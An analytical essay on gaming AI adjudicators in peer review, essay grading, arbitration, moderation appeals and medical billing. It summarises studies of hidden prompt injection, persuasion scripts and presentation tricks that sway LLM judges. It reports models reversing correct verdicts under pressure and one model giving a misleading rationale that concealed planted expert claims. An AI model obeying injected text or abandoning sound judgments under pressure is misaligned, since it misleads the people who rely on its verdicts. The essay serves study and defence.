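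Model size is only a rough guide to which graders are safe, although Wharton's researchers warn against using smaller models for high-stakes grading. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are both small, but the instruction raised the scores they gave on only about 8 to 22% of low-scoring papers, depending on the conference. Newer models aren't always safer either. The instruction raised scores about three-quarters of the time with both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026. How the developer trained a model seems to matter more than its size or age.

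Even for a single model, the effect varies between sets of papers. The same instruction raised GPT-4o mini's scores on 96% of the low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 but on only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. A strict reviewer can also look more robust than it is. GPT-5.4 initially scored at least 88% of papers below 8, so a modest rise would seldom have brought a score up to 8. But its strictness doesn't explain why its scores so rarely rose at all.

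In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues made four versions of one urology paper: one without flaws, and three with flaws planted in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version with and without hidden text that favoured acceptance. The researchers used both a neutral request for a review and a strict one that encouraged criticism, and they repeated every combination 30 times.

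Under the neutral request, the hidden text raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini's average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00, GPT-4o mini's from 3.14 to 4.85, and Claude's from 4.00 to 4.99. Asking for a strict review hardly helped. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it asked for only minor revisions to every manuscript and gave higher scores than it had without the hidden text.

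The hidden text also made the reviews less informative. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%, and for flaws in the methods it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. So even an editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would have been worse off.

These dramatic results come from a narrow experiment. The 30 repetitions measure how consistently the models treated one paper, so the results may not hold for others. All three models were small and are now old. The preprint, *Invisible Text Injection*, dates the experiment to May 2025, well before the release of the models that resisted in the later studies.

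Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 to accept or reject 90 preprints and 90 published articles in critical care and cardiology. They then hid text in the papers asking for the opposite decision. The models reversed their decisions in 84.4% of cases, ranging from 57.2% for Claude to 100% for DeepSeek.

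The headline figure is a limited measure of what authors could gain from hidden text. The models had initially accepted 89% of the papers, so most of the hidden texts asked for a rejection, which no author wants. An author would benefit only from reversing one of the 77 initial rejections, and the models changed 58 of those (75%) to acceptances. That rate is still high, although a few of the reversals may be due to chance because each model judged each version only once.

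The high acceptance rate also limits what an exploit is worth. If a paper already has an 89% chance of a favourable review, cheating can raise that chance by at most 11 percentage points. Student essays may be similar, since Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a tendency towards generous marks there too. The drawback of generous graders is that they are bad at sorting good work from bad.

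When Tomazini and colleagues warned the models that a manuscript might contain hidden text, Claude detected it in 98.8% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 38.9%. DeepSeek detected it in 61.1% and changed its recommendation almost every time. In contrast, the frontier models in the Wharton experiment mostly ignored the hidden text without mentioning it. An operator therefore can't assume that a file is clean because a model reports no hidden text, or that the verdict is sound because the model reports some.

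### Tests without stakes

Nobody gained or lost anything from the verdicts in these experiments, so the results could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers generally questioned a model directly, whereas an exam board or a journal may clean the file first and have a person check the result. In that respect the experiments overstate the danger. But most of them tried only a few simple instructions, and someone with money at stake would keep looking and use whatever worked best. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that wording mattered more than anything else they varied, and that the best wording controlled the outcome almost completely. An average over several wordings therefore understates what a determined searcher could achieve.

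*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes a test closer to ordinary use, which involved uploading 100 real computer science papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through their public websites, as a busy reviewer might. The models followed the instructions hidden in the papers 78% of the time. Some of the instructions were to refuse the review rather than to praise the paper, so 78% isn't the rate of undeserved good reviews.

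The best evidence from a setting with real consequences comes from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference where some reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers hid text in the submitted papers, using phrases that a model would tend to repeat in its review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a scheme of this kind caught hundreds of reviewers. The organisers traced 795 reviews to 506 people, checked each case by hand and rejected 497 papers.

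Hidden text reaches the models that reviewers use in practice, and many reviewers pass on the result without noticing anything odd. But the organisers couldn't count the reviews in which a model had ignored the phrases, so the success rate is unknown. A model might also agree to repeat an odd phrase but refuse to praise a bad paper, which is a less innocent request. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that evidence of manipulation changing official conference or journal decisions "remains limited".

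It is unclear which models grading products run. Tomazini and colleagues chose free or cheap models because individual reviewers are most likely to use those. A company that marks hundreds of thousands of scripts has a similar reason to pick a cheap model, and a school that buys the service may not know which one it is getting. The choice of model could matter more than anything the student does, since the same hidden text might gain nothing from one model and two points out of ten from another. None of the experiments above covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models of late 2026. They probably resist simple hidden commands at least as well as their predecessors did, but a cheap grading product may use neither.

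### Length, layout and claimed authority

Hidden text leaves evidence in the file, so a cautious student would change the visible text instead.

LLM judges respond strongly to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University that tested five features of presentation. Changing them reversed the judge's choice between answers 28.6% of the time on average. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length did so in 36.6% of cases in a separate set. GPT-4o is now an old model. Reversals are also easiest when two answers are nearly equal, so these rates don't show that a poor answer can often beat a good one.

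Experiments with research papers give a better idea of the size of the effect. In one by Yang and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, the attackers kept the scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. They succeeded 75.1% of the time, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. A similar experiment by Baumann and colleagues found a rise of 0.45 points. Both gains are larger than the quarter of a point that hidden text added with the frontier models Wharton tested. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but a rational cheat would probably try rewriting before hidden text.

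The AI reviewers in Yang's experiment sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of limitations that hadn't changed. This may not mean the rewriting was cheating, since a careful human might also have softened if it had explained a limitation better. A test by Dycke and Gurevych, also in the survey, makes that innocent explanation harder to believe. They made 391 edits that broke the scientific support for a paper's claims and 540 that left it intact, and the AI reviewers' scores showed no significant difference between the two. If a reviewer responds to wording but not to broken reasoning, authors have little reason to work on the reasoning.

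Hatzel and colleagues, however, found that repeatedly revising against an LLM reviewer didn't consistently improve the evaluation. Human reviewers have quirks too, and the survey cites work that found both people and models sensitive to things like citations, confidence and framing. But authors can consult an AI reviewer, unlike a human one, as often as they like before submitting.

Claims of authority can also sway AI graders. No More Marking, which runs large writing assessments for schools, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat 398 comparisons that teachers had made between stories by ten-year-olds. When the researchers added made-up expert opinions in favour of the weaker story, the model changed 75% of its decisions to match and then agreed with the teachers only 15% of the time.

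In that test the false experts appeared in the model's instructions, which a pupil can't edit. The researchers then put similar claims inside the stories, and in the one pair they describe, the model consistently switched to the story it had previously rejected. The model justified its choice by discussing spelling and organisation and never mentioned the experts. A pupil who appealed would have received a plausible but misleading explanation. This result comes from one pair of stories and a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how often the tactic would work today.

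Swapping the order of the stories also changed 23% of the model's decisions, and the model tended to prefer whichever came second. Human judges have a much weaker position bias, choosing the script on the left in 51% of more than 37 million decisions. Pupils can't exploit the model's bias unless they control the order, but it adds luck to the results, which makes it harder for anyone to learn which wordings work.

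### A model's preference for its own writing

Some AI judges favour text that they, or a closely related model, wrote. An applicant or student can exploit this with almost no search by guessing which model the adjudicator uses and asking that model to draft the submission.

Self-preference is hard to measure because the model's draft may really be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. If a model ranked its own output on these tasks above work that met the standard, quality wouldn't explain the preference.

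Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. This is discouraging compared with the results on hidden commands, where at least some developers' newer models do much better than their older ones.

The effect may be small in some kinds of work. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters judge the same stories and found that they favoured their own character or model family only slightly. The judge's character did affect the scores, so a writer might gain more from knowing the judge's preferences than from having the same developer.

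Even a model's slight preference for its own writing can matter when many similar applicants compete for a few places, as in résumé screening. Suppose 200 equally good applicants compete for 20 interviews, and half of them write their résumés with the employer's model. If those 100 people get 12 of the interviews instead of 10, each has a 12% chance and everyone else has an 8% chance. If 180 applicants use the model and its preference stays equally strong, their chance falls to about 10.3%, barely above the 10% they would have if nobody used it, while the other 20 have a chance of about 6.9%. Hardly anyone then profits from the exploit, but an honest applicant has to use it to avoid falling behind.

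## Persuasion in arbitration and content moderation appeals

Someone who appeals a verdict knows more than someone filing for the first time. The decision shows which way the adjudicator leaned, and the reasons show which points mattered, so the appellant can focus on those points. In many systems, such as insurers' appeals desks and platforms' appeal forms, usually only the person who lost submits arguments.

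People appeal because first decisions are often wrong, and appeals would be pointless if the adjudicator never reversed a decision. The risk is that a model will reverse decisions under pressure, without new facts or a better argument. In a single case this can look just like correcting an error, since both produce a new verdict with new reasons. Over many cases with known answers, a model that corrects errors should reverse a much larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones.

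### Challenging a verdict after the fact

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini would change their decisions when challenged. Each model picked the better of two chatbot answers in 100 pairs. The models changed 2 of their 200 decisions when the question was repeated, and none when neutrally asked for a second look. The researchers then pushed back by expressing doubt, arguing for one of the answers, or claiming that experts disagreed. When the pushback always favored the answer the model had rejected, as an appellant's would, the models reversed 49% of their decisions overall and 74% when told that experts disagreed.

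The models abandoned wrong verdicts, meaning those that conflicted with human preferences, only slightly more often than right ones (54% versus 45%). About 68% of the first verdicts had been right. Challenging 100 verdicts would therefore reverse about 31 right ones and correct about 17 wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 68% to roughly 55%.

Whether such a judge does harm on appeal depends on who appeals. At these rates, challenges improve accuracy as long as more than about 45% of the challenged verdicts were wrong. Appeals in Medicare Advantage may well meet that condition, since most succeed. But the mix of appeals would change if people learned that the adjudicator readily reverses its verdicts when challenged. Parties with bad cases, who now mostly accept a denial, would start to appeal, and each would have close to an even chance of winning.

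In a second version of the test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the model had already decided. The models reversed 19.4% of their decisions but chose the recommended answer no more often than before. This implies that about 9 decisions in 100 moved towards the recommended answer and 11 moved away from it. The models seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge recommended.

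That is enough for an appellant, who wins if the verdict is reversed when there are only two outcomes. However, the same arithmetic suggests that challenges to the first verdict succeeded less than a fifth of the time in this version, so 49% may not be typical even for these two models.

The outcome also depended on when the challenger stopped. In a series of challenges, 10% of decisions differed from the original after the first challenge, which expressed doubt. That share rose to 39% after a claim about experts and fell to 19% after an argument based on evidence. An appellant who can stop once the verdict has changed would do better than one who has to argue to the end.

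The models' confidence ratings gave little warning of reversals, since they were 70 or more out of 100 for every decision, including those later reversed. After a reversal, the new explanation had little in common with the old one, which suggests that the models were justifying a new conclusion rather than correcting a specific mistake. However, both models are now old, and 100 pairs is a small sample.

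### The Wiggle Framework

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta preprint dated 25 August, reports a larger experiment on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 14 judging tasks included deciding whether a message was toxic, whether a request was harmful, and whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers recorded each model's first verdict and then pushed back for up to ten turns, a procedure they call the Wiggle Framework. Each of four scripts used a different tactic: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or a false claim that other reviewers disagreed. A fifth condition mixed the scripts, and in a sixth another LLM wrote each challenge to suit the conversation so far.

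The abstract reports that models changed 25–71% of their verdicts under fixed pushback and 62–91% against the LLM persuader. These ranges match the paper's averages for individual tasks, so they show variation between tasks rather than between models. The 25–71% range also matches only the results for the most effective script, the false claim about other reviewers, on yes-or-no questions. On one safety task with a five-point scale, counterarguments changed 2% of verdicts. Averaged over all tasks and all six kinds of pressure, GPT-5 changed 58% of its verdicts and Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19%.

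The range for the persuader seems to include verdicts that changed only temporarily, or that only one of the three persuader models changed. At the tenth turn, about 55% of yes-or-no verdicts and 45% of five-point verdicts differed from the original verdicts.

The results after one challenge are a better guide to appeals that consist of a single written submission. On yes-or-no questions, the average rate of changed verdicts ranged from 14% for mild doubt to 32% for the false claim about other reviewers. On five-point scales, it ranged from 0.5% to 22%. Part of the difference between yes-or-no questions and five-point scales arises because a five-point verdict generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

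On the tasks with known answers, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those the persuader caused. Improvements significantly outnumbered errors in only 3 of 60 combinations of task, scale and tactic. This doesn't mean that the models favoured wrong answers, because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose. But a system that lets parties press a model until it changes its verdict will usually produce worse decisions, unless most of the parties who press it deserved to win.

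The researchers chose borderline items, which raised the rates. On an ordinary sample for one task, the share of verdicts changed by the scripts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the persuader still changed about 70%. People probably appeal borderline decisions more than clear ones, so the harder sample may resemble a real pool of appeals. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show that models change their verdicts more easily than people would.

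The most useful finding for someone looking for an exploit is that a model's weaknesses carried over between subjects. In seven of the nine models, largely the same tactics worked best across the different sets of questions. A party that knew which model the adjudicator ran could therefore practise on free public questions before using the same tactic in a dispute. It would learn which tactic to choose but not how often to expect success, because success rates varied a lot between tasks.

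Operators could easily miss the problem. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated a question or altered it trivially, the lowest rate of the nine models. Under sustained pressure it changed 44%, the fourth-highest.

### Arguing against an opponent

In arbitration, the other party can answer, which is a safeguard that most appeal forms lack. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of advocacy matters when both sides are heard. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 model set-ups then acted as the judge.

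Each advocate argued randomly chosen sides, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The stronger advocates typically won 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and more than 90% of the time against the weakest.

Stronger advocates are supposed to have some advantage in court. Suttle and Lillis write that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so". In a case that divided real judges, a better legal argument may be a good reason to rule for one side. The researchers therefore repeated the test after giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up on substance. The gap between stronger and weaker advocates changed little for most judges, so part of the stronger advocates' advantage probably came from presentation.

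An AI judge can seem unmoved by advocacy because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, or because it tends to pick whichever party comes first. Suttle and Lillis found signs of this in some of their judges. An operator who picks the least persuadable model could therefore end up with one that ignores the arguments.

In an evenly balanced dispute over $100,000, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth $10,000. The advocates in this experiment were ordinary commercial models, so a party could use the better one for a few dollars. Its opponent could do the same, which would cancel the advantage. The party most likely to lose out is one that writes its own submission without knowing that the choice of drafting tool matters.

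### What the Resolution Simulator shows a party

The AI Arbitrator gives the parties little chance to push back on a verdict because they never see the model's analysis of the key issues or the draft award.

The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* lets one party test a dispute without a human arbitrator. According to the AAA's page on the tool, the user uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the model's summaries, and receives an issue-by-issue analysis and a non-binding decision. The AAA lists "testing strategies" among the tool's uses, so a party can write the strongest reply it expects from its opponent and see whether its own case survives. The value of this test depends on how accurately the party predicts the opponent's reply.

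The simulator clearly shares a system with the real adjudicator, since the AAA calls it "powered by the AI Arbitrator". But the AAA doesn't name the underlying model in its descriptions, so the two products may run different models or different versions of the same one. The version could matter a great deal, because in *Jagged Judges* the two Gemini models had less similar weaknesses than most pairs of models from different companies.

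The law firm Dechert advises clients to organise submissions for "AI readability", with clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements, and suggests testing the whole package on the simulator. A human arbitrator would probably welcome most of those changes too. Dechert's advice is to make the case easier to follow, which is very different from testing dozens of wordings to find one that happens to produce a favourable ruling.

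A party that did test dozens of wordings could easily mistake luck for a real effect. If the simulated damages vary from run to run, the best of six versions will look better than the rest even when the wording has no effect. The party would have to run each version several times to tell the difference, so the cost of a search will depend largely on the price of a run and any limit on repeats.

The simulator also can't show what the human arbitrator will do. If arbitrators often depart from the model's draft, a simulated win is a weak prediction of the award. If they sign most drafts with light edits, the simulation is close to a preview of the award that only the party that paid for it has seen.

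Dechert expected the simulator in June 2026, but the AAA's page lists it for August and for commercial as well as construction cases. The AAA excludes disputes between insurers and medical providers, where the same parties file many cases and would have the most to gain from repeated testing.

### What a court can do about it

A party that lost to an exploit might ask a court to set the award aside. The Osman case shows that this is possible, but only on narrow grounds. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes Osman as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

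On 22 April, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) rejected the argument that the arbitrator had misapplied the law on deadlines. A court may not review the merits of an award, so even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands. But Osman won on procedure, because the parties had jointly chosen an arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to a decision by that person.

The court inferred on the balance of probabilities, without requiring expert evidence, that the arbitrator had used AI. It relied on the fact that the citation numbers led to unrelated cases and the false references were the only legal support for the arbitrator's own reasoning. The court also explained that writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it. Writing reasons may not provide the same check for an LLM, because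 the models in Dutta and Moharir's experiment readily produced new explanations after changing sides.

The court added that an award might stand if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a less significant issue. Wolters Kluwer similarly argues that the award could have stood if the arbitrator had checked that the authorities were real.

This would rarely help the victim of an exploit. If a brief's wording had swayed the model, the award could still cite real cases and apply them plausibly, without showing that the wording had any influence. A court that can't review the merits would have little to examine. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator have also agreed to the model's role, so they would struggle to argue that the arbitration departed from the procedure they chose. A party that found a hidden instruction in its opponent's exhibits would have a stronger case, since US law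 allows a court to set aside an award obtained by fraud.

### Creators, sellers and advertisers

A content moderation decision can be worth as much money as a small arbitration. A video creator who loses a channel loses its advertising income. A suspended seller can't trade and may have stock or payments tied up, and an advertiser may miss the few weeks when a campaign was worth running. Suppose a seller makes $500 a day and would otherwise stay suspended for 60 days. Immediate reinstatement is worth $30,000, so a tactic that raises the chance of immediate reinstatement by one percentage point is worth $300. If the appeal takes 30 days, reinstatement is worth half as much. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to win at the first, fastest stage, which is also the stage a platform is most likely to automate.

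The likely repeat filer here is a consultant who writes appeals for hundreds of sellers and sees which ones succeed.

*Jagged Judges* suggests that its results could matter in automated moderation appeals, where the user, or an LLM acting for the user, supplies a counterargument. It also notes that most LLM judges today give a single verdict and probably never face pushback. Several of its tasks closely resemble moderation decisions. The scripts changed 10–25% of verdicts on average when the models judged toxicity, and 35–71% when they judged whether a text was AI-generated. A creator accused of posting AI-written material may therefore have a better chance of persuading a model to change its verdict than one accused of abuse, whether or not the accusation is true. Stylistic clues are weak evidence of who wrote something, so a model may have little to support its verdict when somebody objects.

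The form of the verdict also affected the direction of the changes. On yes-or-no questions, more of the changes went towards the stricter answer, such as "toxic" or "unsafe", while on five-point scales more went towards the lenient one. Someone appealing a removal wants the lenient answer, but the EU's complaint procedure is also open to people who reported a post that stayed up, so a seller could use it to press for the removal of a rival's listing. A platform's choice of scale may therefore unintentionally favour one kind of complainant. However, the figures combine verdicts that started out strict with those that started out lenient, so they don't show how likely either kind of appeal is to succeed.

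Appeals against removals lack the safeguard that an opponent provides in arbitration. The people a rule protects, such as the target of an abusive post or the buyers of counterfeit goods, usually have no part in the appeal. If a seller falsely claims that independent experts have cleared its products, there is no opponent to object.

The EU requires larger platforms to involve people in these appeals, which limits the damage as long as those people do more than confirm the model's recommendation. A platform's reversal rate won't show whether they do. If a platform reverses half of the suspensions that users appeal, its first decisions may be careless, or its appeals may be too easy to win by persuasion. The platform would learn more by checking how many successful appeals contained new facts.

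The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies provide an outside check mainly on appeals that a platform wrongly rejects. A user who wins reinstatement with an exploit has no reason to go to them, so they will never receive the case unless somebody who reported the content pursues it.

### Human judges have leanings too

Advocates studied adjudicators long before AI was used to decide cases. Lawyers read an arbitrator's past awards, ask colleagues about the arbitrator, and choose or reject candidates accordingly. The Quebec Superior Court treated the freedom to choose a decision-maker by expertise and experience as one of arbitration's main advantages. If it is legitimate to learn that an arbitrator dislikes long briefs, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to learn the same about a model.

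Models may also resist appeals to sympathy better than people do. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment based on a real war crimes case that varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Human judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant, although sympathy had no legal relevance, and gave precedent less weight than law students did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. In a second experiment, described in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), an LLM reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while judges did so in 52%, but sympathy affected neither the LLM nor the judges.

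Some of those judges may have departed from the rule because they thought the result unfair, so the 52% figure isn't simply a measure of incompetence. The experiments also used cases with a legally correct answer. Suttle and Lillis chose cases without one and found that the quality of the advocate made a large difference to the models' decisions. A party may gain little by telling a model a sad story but a lot by giving it a better-written legal argument.

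AI adjudicators differ from human judges mainly in how much a party can learn about them. Detecting a wording change that shifts outcomes by five percentage points takes about 3,200 decisions. If one model decides every case, those 3,200 decisions are enough. If 100 arbitrators with different tastes share the cases, a party would need 320,000 decisions to learn as much about all of them, and no arbitrator hears 3,200 cases in a reasonable time. With a simulator, a party can also do something close to having the model decide the same dispute 40 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which a lawyer cannot ask of an arbitrator.

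Both sides can usually learn a human arbitrator's reputation, but a party that discovers a quirk in an AI model can keep it secret. A brief that exploits the quirk also works in every case until somebody changes the model, whereas one written to suit a particular human arbitrator may annoy the next.

Having a single model also helps its operator, who can study the same 3,200 decisions and protect every later case with one repair, whereas nobody can correct the habits of 100 arbitrators at once. But the operator has to know which quirk to look for, and the losing parties, who might otherwise complain, can't tell from an award that their opponent exploited one.

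## Insurance claims and the contest over medical billing

A US hospital sends the same insurer thousands of claims and learns from the payments what the insurer accepts. The insurer learns how each hospital bills and how often it contests a reduced payment. Both now use AI to handle claims, and each has enough data to adapt well to the other's software.

At many health systems, an AI scribe listens to an ordinary visit and drafts a note for the doctor to review and sign. A human coder or a coding program then turns the note into billing codes for the insurance claim, including one for the level of the visit, from 1 (simplest) to 5 (most complex). According to the physician Dashevsky's *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (2026), the claim often goes to the insurer without the doctor having seen the final codes. The insurer's software checks the codes against its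 rules. The insurer may then pay, ask for the medical record, deny the claim, or pay for a lower level than the doctor billed, which is called downcoding. The doctor can accept the result or contest it.

Insurers usually pay a fixed sum for each type of hospital admission, and more if the patient has complications. One extra diagnosis on the claim can therefore add a lot to the payment.

Automatic checks often cover only the claim and not the medical record. Providers gain from anything in the clinical note that supports a higher code, while insurers gain from any payment cut that would cost the provider more to contest than the amount cut.

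### Visits at systems that adopted AI scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examines outpatient visits at six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. The analysis had no comparison group of systems without scribes.

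A change in the coding rules in the middle of the study period confounds this trend. Since 2021, the level of a visit has depended mainly on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or on the total time, and less on how much history and examination the doctor wrote down. According to Trilliant, scribes spread fastest only in the two years or so before it published, so they could not have had much effect for most of the period.

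Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024. This comparison avoids the change itself, but doctors may still have been getting used to it during that period. High-level billing for established patients rose in every group of diagnoses, by 2 points for ear diseases and by 16 for "factors influencing health status", a category that includes check-ups.

Trilliant's earlier research can serve as a rough substitute for the missing comparison group. Across physician offices, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is close to the bottom of the range for the six systems, although the measures differ somewhat. Much of the increase at those systems would probably have happened without scribes.

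Trilliant considers fraud an unlikely explanation, partly because it would take a conspiracy between vendors or between doctors at unrelated systems. That argument is weak because no conspiracy is needed. If hospitals prefer the tool that brings in the most revenue, vendors will tend to build tools that code generously. But Trilliant is right that scribes make coding easier to audit by creating a digital record of each visit.

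*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, using about 1.2 million visits at one California health system, UCSF, from January 2023 to April 2025. Adopters' billing rose relative to the others' by about $3,044 per doctor a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so some of the gain was payment for extra work. Insurers didn't deny a larger share of adopters' claims, which could mean that the coding was accurate or that insurers failed to notice it wasn't. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

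Vendors' customers report larger gains. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a hospital system whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the UCSF figure. The figure comes from a report on the results of one scribe vendor, Suki, which has an obvious interest in a high number.

### Hospital stays and one diagnosis

Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, looked at hospital stays instead. Its study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), used commercial claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. It compared the 10% of hospitals where complex coding had grown most with the other 90%. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the top 10%, and from 51.2%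 to 55.4% at the rest.

Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees a gap in growth, so the gap alone is weak evidence about its cause. Wennberg and colleagues also inferred the role of AI from the timing, surveys and vendors' announcements, rather than by comparing hospitals with and without AI. The fast-growing hospitals started lower, so part of their rise may have been catching up, but that wouldn't explain why they ended more than four points above the rest.

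A hospital can receive more for a birth if it records the diagnosis code for anaemia from blood loss. At hospitals where use of this code grew by at least 30%, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while at other hospitals it barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.2%. In the first group, the share of stays with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. These hospitals started with about 20 transfusions per 100 diagnoses, but had only about five extra transfusions per 100 extra diagnoses. The newly coded patients were therefore either less ill than the earlier ones or not anaemic at all. Doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron rather than a transfusion, so these figures don't prove that the diagnoses were false.

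The best evidence here that some of the rise is inflation comes from an audit by one Blue Cross Blue Shield plan. The plan examined maternity cases at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. However, the plan had picked one of the most extreme systems in the country and had a financial interest in the result. The audit also didn't show that AI, rather than overzealous human coders, was responsible.

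Wennberg and colleagues attribute nearly 2 percentage points of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. HFMA (2026), a trade body for health care finance, reports a broader estimate by Blue Health Intelligence of $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years, most of it outpatient, and describes AI-enabled coding as the cause. The inpatient analysis can't show that AI was the cause, because it didn't measure which hospitals used AI. Earlier research also found that hospital bills shifted towards more severe diagnoses between 2012 and 2019, when people coded by hand.

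### What both sides accept

PHTI's report draws on a private workshop in January 2026 with leaders from insurers, health systems, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. It has no claims analysis or comparison group of its own. Insurers at the workshop described an immediate jump in coding when providers switched on AI tools. According to Axios, providers in the group agreed that coding had intensified, which makes the claim somewhat more credible because they had a reason to deny it. But the institute's director told Axios that there weren't yet good data for 2025, when scribes became widespread.

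The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, simpler cases moving out of hospitals, and changes in the coding rules. As evidence, it cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. However, analysts calculate that index from the codes hospitals bill, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded more aggressively. Ageing also can't explain why the use of anaemia codes at the audited system grew more than seven times as fast as at other hospitals in the same market.

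The AHA has a better point about the insurers' own behaviour. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans more for members with more recorded illnesses, so insurers profit from extra diagnoses. The AHA cites an estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Insurers therefore have an incentive to report more illness to the government than they accept on hospital claims.

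Fuller recording probably explains a good part of the rise, because busy doctors leave things out. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a cancer practice where scribes raised the number of documented diagnoses per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. The extra diagnoses may all have been real, but accurate notes can still raise spending without any change in care, because insurers set their prices when doctors recorded less. If doctors' notes become more complete overall, insurers can bring spending back down by lowering the price of each code, and doctors who never bought a scribe lose money. Those doctors then need a scribe to keep up, just as the honest applicant needs to use the employer's model.

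### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have acted before the evidence is settled. In 2025 Cigna announced a policy, R49, that would reduce some level 4 and 5 visits by one level from 1 October. The policy targets doctors who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill high levels when the main diagnosis and other details on the claim don't suggest a high level (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna gave earache and sore throat as examples. It expected almost 99% of the clinicians in its network, and more than 97% of those who bill level 4 or 5, to be unaffected.

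Doctors' organisations objected that a diagnosis can't show how complex a visit was. A patient may come in with a sore throat and also need changes to the treatment of two chronic illnesses. The AMA (2025), the main US doctors' association, asked Cigna to withdraw the policy because it conflicted with the coding guidelines. If the policy cuts the payment for a correctly coded visit because the main diagnosis sounds minor, the automatic check has a flaw that favours the insurer that designed it.

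Downcoding may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to restrain. If doctors expect claims with more diagnoses to be downcoded less often, they have more reason to use a scribe that captures every condition.

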